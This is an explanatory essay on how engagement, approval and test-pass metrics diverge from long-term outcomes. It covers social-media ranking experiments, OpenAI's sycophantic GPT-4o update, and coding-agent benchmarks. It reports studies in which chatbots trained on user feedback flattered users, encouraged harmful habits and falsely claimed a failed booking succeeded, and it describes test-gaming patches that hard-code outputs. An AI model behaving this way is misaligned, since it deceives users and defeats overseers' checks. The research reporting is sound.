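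A post-period gives no result until the treatment has ended, so the researchers added another group that also received the new ads. They drew this group's members afresh each day from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the old ads. Both groups saw the new ads on any given day, but one had been seeing them for months and the other had hardly seen them before. Comparing the two each day let the researchers measure users' learning as it happened.

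For ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, the learned effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, at roughly the same rate in every case. The curves had approximately the form

learned effect after t days = L(1 − e^(−kt))

where L is the final effect and k is the shared learning rate. A known k lets an analyst forecast L early. If half of the learning should have happened by now, the final effect will be twice what the analyst has measured so far. Doubling the measurement also doubles its random error, however, which is a serious limitation when the effect is small.

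The researchers also built a model that predicts the learned effect from short-term metrics, so that Google would not need a long study for every change. Their paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that the effect depends on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they lead to. The model does the same job as a surrogate index, but each data point is a whole experiment, usually about three months long, so Hohnhold and colleagues had very few. Several came from similar changes, and the researchers warn that in that situation standard checks can seriously overstate how well a model will do on new data. They also left out changes to page design, whose effects they found much harder to model.

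Google acted on these results in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which ads appear to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It later cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues describe the effect on both users and the business as positive, though they give no revenue figures and were assessing their own employer's decision.

The study is strong evidence that immediate clicks can mispredict later clicks, because its design isolates the change in users' behaviour. Its evidence about welfare is indirect. People who learn to ignore ads have probably found them unhelpful, but the researchers measured clicks, not whether searchers were better off.

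### Reversals that took months to appear

Facebook's data scientists found a similar delay with notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes their account, describes an experiment in which some users received only the few notifications judged most relevant. These users visited Facebook less at first. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the service more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Visits slowly recovered and ended up higher than with the usual notifications.

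According to the same account, satisfaction also rose, so in this case retention and at least one measure of welfare eventually moved in the same direction. The experiment changed both how many notifications people received and which ones, but the quoted passages don't show how much of the gain came from each change.

Instagram, which Meta also owns, used to choose notifications by how likely a user was to click on them. But a click can add no activity if the user would have opened the app anyway. When the team instead chose notifications by how much extra activity each one would cause, it sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement, according to Meta (2022). Relying on past engagement also made the notifications repetitive. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) gives the example of someone who likes both short videos and "stories"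 but has recently tapped on more stories, and so receives notifications only about stories.

Despite these findings, notifications from nearly every major social media app increased in the months after July 2023, according to data from the analytics firm Measure Protocol in Axios' *How to stop the social media notifications you didn't ask for* (2024).

Cunningham and colleagues collected several other cases in which early and later measurements gave different results. The table lists them alongside the notification experiment.

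| Change | Early reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends some users fewer notifications | Fewer visits | More use after a year |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above that of a holdout group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality checks, such as its clickbait penalty, for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
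| YouTube aims for clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone (2012) | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

In each case, a company that relied on a one- or two-week test would probably have made the wrong choice for its long-term business. Like Google's poor ads, clickbait, tabloid videos and unnecessary notifications get a reaction before users find out whether they were worth it. Disappointed users then take time to change their habits.

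The table can't show how common such reversals are. Its entries come from company statements, leaked documents and books, and people are more likely to retell a surprising reversal than a test whose early result held up. At Netflix, early and later readings led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time, but the later readings covered only 63 days. The reversals at Facebook took between a month and two years to appear, so a 63-day comparison might have missed them.

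Immediate engagement is also a fairly good predictor of long-term use. Several platforms have kept some users on mainly chronological feeds instead of ranking posts by predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spend substantially less time on the service and are less likely to keep using it, with differences that last for months or years. In one Facebook test, time spent was 3% lower after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In experiments in 2020, chronological feeds reduced time spent over three months by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. If the tests are comparable, the short test showed the correct direction of the effect but understated its size.

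Workshop participants also said that some kinds of engagement predict retention better than others. A long comment was a better sign than a short one, and bookmarking a post or following its author was a better sign than just seeing it. But it is difficult to find the weights on each kind of engagement that would maximise retention, because experiments can test only a few combinations and past data mix the effect of a post with differences between the people who saw it.

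### Hiding the ads on Facebook

A recent experiment on Facebook is evidence that some things that irritate users don't eventually drive them away, although the Google study might suggest otherwise. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 1,810 American users, who installed a browser extension on their computers. Before the experiment, about one item in eight in their feeds was an ad. For some participants, the extension hid ads, cutting the number they saw by 82%.

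Over six weeks, these participants spent only 6% more time on Facebook and viewed 9% more content. For time spent, the elasticity (the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another) was about 6/82 = 0.07, which is very weak. The researchers cite a nine-year experiment on Facebook that found a similar elasticity, 0.094.

The effect also did not grow over time. The researchers combined several measures of use into an index and expressed the change in standard deviations (SD), a unit that reflects how much people ordinarily differ from one another. Use rose by 0.03 SD over the first six weeks and by 0.02 SD over nineteen weeks, so the six-week result would have been a roughly accurate forecast of the nineteen-week effect.

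The researchers also asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks. Economists use this amount to measure how much a service is worth to its users, and hiding the ads did not change it. By that measure, the experiment provides no evidence that heavy advertising keeps people on Facebook at the expense of their welfare. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that users tolerate ads far better than they would a subscription fee.

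This result is compatible with Google's. Google measured whether people kept clicking on ads, while the Facebook experiment measured whether they kept using the site, and people can learn to ignore ads without leaving. In another part of the Facebook experiment, the extension replaced participants' ads with the same number of ads chosen for other people. Their active time and the amount of content they viewed both fell by 13% in the long run. On both services, the quality of the ads affected later behaviour.

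The experiment has some limits. The extension worked only on computers, and by the nineteenth week up to half the participants in some groups had dropped out, though at similar rates in each group. The researchers asked about the value of Facebook after six weeks, so they did not test whether that value changed later. They also held the feed's content constant. If advertising leads a platform to favour more divisive posts because they hold attention, hiding the ads from a few hundred people would not reveal that harm.

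### What YouTube and Facebook changed their metrics to

In 2012, YouTube began optimizing for watch time instead of clicks. Misleading titles work less well under this metric, because viewers who feel cheated stop watching. The change is often considered a success, and the reported benefit was that people kept coming back. That supports the claim that clicks predict retention poorly. But watch time is still a measure of engagement, and the result doesn't show whether viewers were better off.

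YouTube later added surveys that ask people what they thought of a particular video. Few people answer them, so the company trained a model on the answers it gets to predict what everyone else would have said, and it uses the predictions in its ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using such surveys. One of them reported that predicted and actual answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2, which means that the predictions account for about 4% (0.2²) of the variation in people's answers.

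Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. Participants had found that asking users whether a post angers them often gets different results from asking whether it would anger people in general. On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5, so one YouTube survey offered mostly favourable options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Surveys provide information about what people value that clicks don't, but they are still short-term metrics. Someone who rates a video highly just after watching it may feel differently about spending an evening watching fifty of them.

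Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this.

Facebook's best-known change came in 2018, when it rebuilt its ranking around what it called "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. In a test that year, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Changes in other measures, such as whether the feed seemed relevant or showed the people who mattered to the user, were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

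Null results on well-being are hard to interpret because the effects of ranking on such broad measures are usually smaller than 0.05 SD. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 6,300 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 17,400 in each for 0.03 SD. The Facebook survey would probably have detected an effect of 0.02 SD if half of its respondents were in each group, so it is reasonable evidence that the 2018 change had little effect on people's average well-being compared with the previous ranking. Both groups were using Facebook, so the survey isn't evidence about the effect of Facebook as a whole.

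An average can also hide harm to a minority. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Videos about dieting, for example, may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. One research project at YouTube therefore tried to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average across all users.

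Facebook itself came to distrust engagement as a measure on some subjects. In an internal analysis from 2020, the posts that reached the most people were more likely than average to be rated "bad for the world" by users, and less likely to be rated "good for the world". The ratings are relevant to welfare because these posts were doing well on engagement. In 2021, the company stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares.

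Behaviour on a platform is also an uncertain guide to what people want. A Meta document from 2021, later quoted in a Massachusetts court case against the company, describes a setting that hides the number of likes on a post. When people had to turn the setting on, 0.72% did, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. A company could conclude from the first figure that almost nobody wanted the setting, or from the second that about a third of users did.

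### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

The most direct comparison between engagement and people's own judgements is the audit of Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

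The recent tweets served as the baseline. Without them, the researchers could not have told whether angry tweets in someone's feed came from the algorithm or just from the accounts that person had chosen to follow. They also asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, to compare what the algorithm selected with what people said they valued.

| Outcome | Engagement-based ranking compared with recent tweets (SD) |
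|---|---|
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

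Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm makes people spend more time on the service. Overall, people said they slightly preferred the tweets it chose to recent ones, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones.

The audit supports the claim that engagement can differ from what people say they want, but it covers only ratings of individual tweets at one point in time. Milli and colleagues didn't test whether short-term engagement predicts retention, and they caution that the changes in how people felt about their opponents may not last. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

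People's stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of their welfare. The researchers built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less political hostility than the engagement-based feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-based feed. Such a feed might make readers more content without improving their attitude towards their opponents. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so they could not show what a platform might achieve by choosing from all its tweets.

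People sometimes engage with posts they dislike by arguing with them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* finds that X's feed amplifies engaging posts that conflict with many users' values, especially Democrats' values. It suggests that Democrats often reply to posts they disagree with, and that the algorithm counts each reply as engagement and then shows them more posts like these. The finding fits this explanation, but no experiment has tested it yet.

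Longer experiments have had mixed results on whether feeds change people's political attitudes. In earlier tests on Meta's platforms, turning off the ranking algorithm had no political effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. People will judge that shift differently depending on their politics, but a company that measured only engagement would see an improvement and not know it had influenced opinions.

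### Ranking posts for social outcomes

Researchers have also tested rankings designed to reduce political hostility. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two of these moved constructive posts up the feed, and one of the two also moved insults and outrage down. A third favoured posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The other two added news from reliable sources or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

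Across all five alternatives, an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 SD. On a 100-point scale, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points. That gap has grown by roughly 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the effect is equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of growth.

The browser extension reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes a day on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking wasn't the best possible for keeping people on the site, since an outside team could improve on it through an extension. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume better social outcomes require giving up engagement. However, the extension changed all three feeds at once, so the experiment can't show how much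 of the fall in hostility came from X, where use increased.

Only three of the ten outcomes the researchers had planned to examine changed significantly, and the evidence for the fall in hostility was weaker than the evidence for the increase in time on X. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey. But the extension did not affect phones, where people do most of their browsing, so a platform that adopted one of these rankings might see larger effects.

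The experiment found no effect on well-being, and users' ratings of their recent experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. Most of that decline came from two of the alternatives, one that added news and one that added posts challenging stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that negative news can be unpleasant and that the changes may have displaced posts people valued.

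Adding news reduced political hostility the most of the five alternatives, by 0.044 SD, but it also produced the largest reported decline in users' ratings of their experience, 0.068 SD. A platform that wanted to optimise for welfare instead of engagement would therefore have to decide which part of welfare to prioritise.

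## What happens when a chatbot is trained on users' immediate approval?

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a recommender system chooses among posts that other people have written. Training a chatbot on users' reactions therefore changes what it tells them, and agreeing with people is an easy way to get a good reaction. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter users, or to side with them when an honest reply would not.

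Companies usually collect approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or by showing users two replies and asking which is better. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model, was popular largely because its training used people's choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. It also reported that prerelease versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. If the report is right, people came to like the model more without it becoming much more capable.

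### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days and published two accounts of it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained how the model's training and testing had gone wrong.

During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies for such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward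 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen while the primary signal stays the same. A user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 7.2 to 6.6. If approval has 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4. The order switches at about 29%, so a modest change in the weights can reverse which reply the training favours.

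Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to launch based on those results.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

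The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds detail about the choice, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

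The two sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people who had talked to the model at length noticed something that the metrics did not show.

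Early return visits and immediate approval both favored launching HH, so tracking return visits did not correct the mistake. At YouTube and Facebook, by contrast, retention data eventually provided evidence against clickbait and needless notifications. If flattery makes people both rate a reply highly and come back the next day, return visits are not an independent check on approval.

This failure appeared within days, so it is an odd example of a short-term metric missing a long-term outcome. It is unclear why users complained within a weekend when those in the A/B tests had been content. One possibility is that people rating replies to their own questions take praise at face value, while people who saw the update in public set out to expose its flattery. For example, one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another possibility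 is that the most vocal users were not typical, and that many others went on enjoying the flattery. OpenAI's accounts don't include the length of the A/B tests or figures for their results.

OpenAI also calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The company changed several things at once and does not report retraining the model with only the new reward removed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that the teams investigating the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This finding agrees with the May account but comes from the same company. The version restored in the rollback, a March update known as GG, was one of those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

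### What OpenAI has since said it optimises for

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. In May it added that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would test for sycophancy before each release. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

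A count of visits doesn't show whether people return to ChatGPT because it helped them, because it flatters them, or because they have stopped doing something for themselves. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a thumbs-up on one reply because people have had time to find out if the advice was bad, but it still measures approval.

The same month, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This was a business target, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that OpenAI trained any model on it. But daily use can influence a model without being part of its training, as it did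 with HH, because staff compare how often users return when they choose which version to release.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already tested what happens when training relies on users' feedback alone. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each of four settings, it held short conversations with another language model, which played the user and supplied the feedback. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

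| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit they wanted to continue | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool has failed | Not hearing about the error | Claim the booking worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The pleasant experience that followed | Leave out the drawbacks |
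| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had almost always behaved well. Most of these conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the chatbot did not need a long horizon to find the exploit. Myopic training would therefore not prevent flattery within a single reply. With horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

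In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. Williams and colleagues consider this unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, so they made most users in those conversations reward good advice. Even when only 2% of these users could be exploited, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the information it had about their character. It encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

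This pattern is hard to see in averages. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are exploitable, and training raises the share of those 20 who approve from 40% to 90%. The company receives ten more thumbs-ups, which raises overall approval by one percentage point and makes the new version look slightly better. An evaluation using ordinary questions would probably miss the problem too. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original.

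Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it sometimes improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking tasks, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

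No real person took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. The experiment is good evidence that training will find exploitable feedback where it exists. It does not estimate how many real users give such feedback, or how far a company's other reward signals would counteract it.

### When people prefer the reply that leaves them surer of themselves

Experiments with real people have measured how flattery affects their judgement as well as the ratings they give. The largest study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), first compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did. On a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts where the community had decided the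 writer was in the wrong.

The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Each person talked to either a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed them or a non-sycophantic one that was critical. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 0.49 points less willing to do something about the conflict, such as apologise. They also rated the responses about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again.

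When people discuss their own quarrels with a chatbot, there is no outside verdict on who was right, so growing more confident is not necessarily a mistake. To address this, Cheng and colleagues ran two further experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where the Reddit community had found them at fault, and received either an affirming or a critical reply. The affirming reply raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

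In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when told an AI had written it, but its affirmation affected their judgement just as much.

The main weakness is that each chatbot or reply either affirmed or disapproved, with no neutral version for comparison, so the gap could come partly from criticism making people doubt themselves. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a control group. In its regression results, chats with an ordinary model moderated people's existing leanings compared with the control group, while chats with a more sycophantic model had no clear effect on them. By that measure, sycophancy harms people by depriving them of the moderating benefit of an ordinary conversation, rather than by pushing them to extremes.

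Other results weaken the claim that people reward flattery and suffer for it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and another 198 got help writing emails. Each person talked to one of four versions of the same model: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no special instructions. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the versions' answers to factual questions, accuracy was 81.9% for the accuracy-first version, 59.6% for the one with no special instructions, and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

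People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, which supports the concern about approval. But the sycophantic versions were not rated significantly higher than the ordinary model. Naveed and Fain also found no significant differences in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails.

Those null results do not rule out real effects. With about 50 people for each version, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were as large as 0.56 SD. The tasks also left little room for accuracy to affect the outcome. The question of whether to adopt a four-day week has no correct answer, and fairly superficial advice can be enough to write a good email about a noisy neighbour. The study shows that an assistant can lose approval by being more accurate, but it does not show that people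 who preferred the other assistants had worse outcomes as a result.

### Students who practised with an AI tutor

The clearest case of a good early score followed by a worse later one is an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared three kinds of help with mathematics practice. One group used GPT Base, which worked like the standard ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which the researchers had instructed, with input from teachers, to give hints rather than answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

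| Group | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The exam result for GPT Tutor comes from Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication. The paper's abstract describes the harm as largely mitigated.

Whether the practice score is a reliable guide depends on the decision. A school using it to choose between the two tutors would have picked the better one, since GPT Tutor had the higher score in both practice and the exam. A school using it to decide whether to give students GPT Base or nothing would have made the wrong choice. A school using it to forecast learning would have expected a large gain from GPT Tutor that did not appear in the exam, because the practice scores included the AI's contribution and students took the exam without AI.

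Bastani and colleagues attribute the lower exam scores to students using GPT Base as a crutch. The students did not fully notice the effect on their learning. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a significant mismatch between how much they thought they had learned and how they performed. A survey after practice would therefore have been a poor substitute for the exam.

This experiment shows that immediate success can go with worse learning, and that a developer can avoid the loss by changing how the tool helps. It can't show that approval training produces a tutor like GPT Base, because the researchers did not train either of the two tools they compared on students' approval.

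### What users can and can't judge at once

Users can often tell what helps them, which is an argument for training chatbots on their approval. They know immediately whether a chatbot understood the question, whether its reply is too long or rude, and whether a suggested recipe includes something they don't eat. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its users also recognised the flattery in the April 2025 update for themselves, and OpenAI would have taken longer to withdraw the update if it had ignored their feedback.

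The defence is weaker when people don't know enough to evaluate the answer, which is often why they asked. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability, and were largely unaware of how sycophancy affected the responses. One participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because they still didn't believe its diagnosis of overfitting, where a model learns its training data too closely to work well on new data. If the diagnosis was correct, the participant gave the chatbot a low rating for a correct answer.

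Users sometimes cannot see the relevant event when they rate a chatbot's response. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated travellers could not see that the booking had failed, so they approved of a false confirmation. A real traveller would find out at the airport, and a rating collected then would be more useful. Hindsight feedback is based on this idea.

Delaying the rating helps less when the chatbot's reply changes the judgement the user will rate it with. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the affirming chatbots as objective, fair or honest. Someone who never apologises to a friend because a chatbot agreed that the friend was at fault may still be grateful for the advice a year later. They would see the lost friendship as confirmation that the chatbot was right, and would rate the advice the same as they did at first.

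People can also value warmth for its own sake. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, and some of them protested that its replacement was cold, according to Fortune (2026). Some of those users had presumably heard the criticisms of GPT-4o and preferred it anyway. Proving them wrong about their own interests would take evidence about how their lives went with and without the model, not just evidence that it was sycophantic.

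### Evidence of harm over months

Evidence of long-term effects is scarce. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions after a single interaction, and did not track whether they later apologised or returned to the chatbot. It is reasonable to infer from the results that sycophancy damages relationships over time, but the study did not test this.

The most serious documented harm is in individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of the conversations lasted weeks or months, and in its messages the chatbot encouraged delusions and, in one case, gave instructions for a suicide. These cases establish that people came to harm while a chatbot validated them, but we can't tell from them how many would have had a crisis anyway, or how much of the chatbot's behaviour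 came from training on approval.

Studies of larger samples don't establish whether chatbots caused users' problems. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But it took that sample after releasing GPT-5, and some people would show such signs whatever chatbot they used. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also ran a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them worse off, or people who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more.

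To test this directly, researchers would randomly assign users to versions of a chatbot trained with and without the approval reward, follow them for months, and measure something other than their satisfaction. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the April update reports such a test. Detecting rare harms would require many users. If one version doubled the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.14%, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than experiments on sycophancy have included so far, but few for a service with 800 million weekly users.

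## Do coding agents that pass today's tests make later work harder?

Developers usually score a coding agent with automated tests, which run its code and check whether it does what it should. An agent can't raise that score by flattering the person who asked for the work. But the tests run when the agent finishes, while the software may stay in use for years and need many more changes. Code that passes the tests can still make those changes slower or riskier, a problem engineers call technical debt.

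### How a benchmark scores a patch

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from the history of open-source projects. In each task, the agent receives a written description of a problem and a copy of the project from just before its developers fixed the problem. The agent produces a patch (a set of edits to the code).

The benchmark runs two groups of tests on the patched project. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the developers' own fix, check whether the patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after that fix, check whether the patch has broken something that used to work. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

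Suppose an online shop's program crashes when a customer orders on 29 February, and the fail-to-pass test places an order on that date. One agent corrects the faulty date calculation. Another leaves the error in place and adds a line that returns a fixed delivery date for 29 February. A third corrects the calculation but pastes it into six places. All three patches pass, so they get the same score.

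The fixed date and the six copies create different kinds of technical debt. The fixed date leaves a fault that a test of another leap-year calculation would have exposed, and a developer who later uses the same calculation for refunds will run into it. The six copies all work, so no test of the program's behaviour would fail because of them, but a developer will have to make every later change to the calculation six times. More tests are the remedy if most of the debt that agents leave is like the fixed date, but if most of it is like the six copies, we need to measure something other than whether the code passes tests.

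### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Maintainers of open-source projects review each proposed patch and decide whether to merge it into the official version. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

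Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

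The human baseline may be too high, because the maintainers could have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If so, the adjustment is too small and the true gap is narrower. The gap could also be wider, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook the lack of new tests in the agents' patches, which real reviewers might not do.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem, and others broke something else in the project. Better tests could have caught these faults. Maintainers rejected other patches for poor code quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. A model can pass more tests without producing many more mergeable patches. Claude 4 Opus had 60 passing patches, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of them. Most of the improvement came from patches that would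 previously have failed the tests and now failed only on code quality. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mainly in code quality.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the patch. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The study covers three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark, and the newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it counted only models that were the best of their time.

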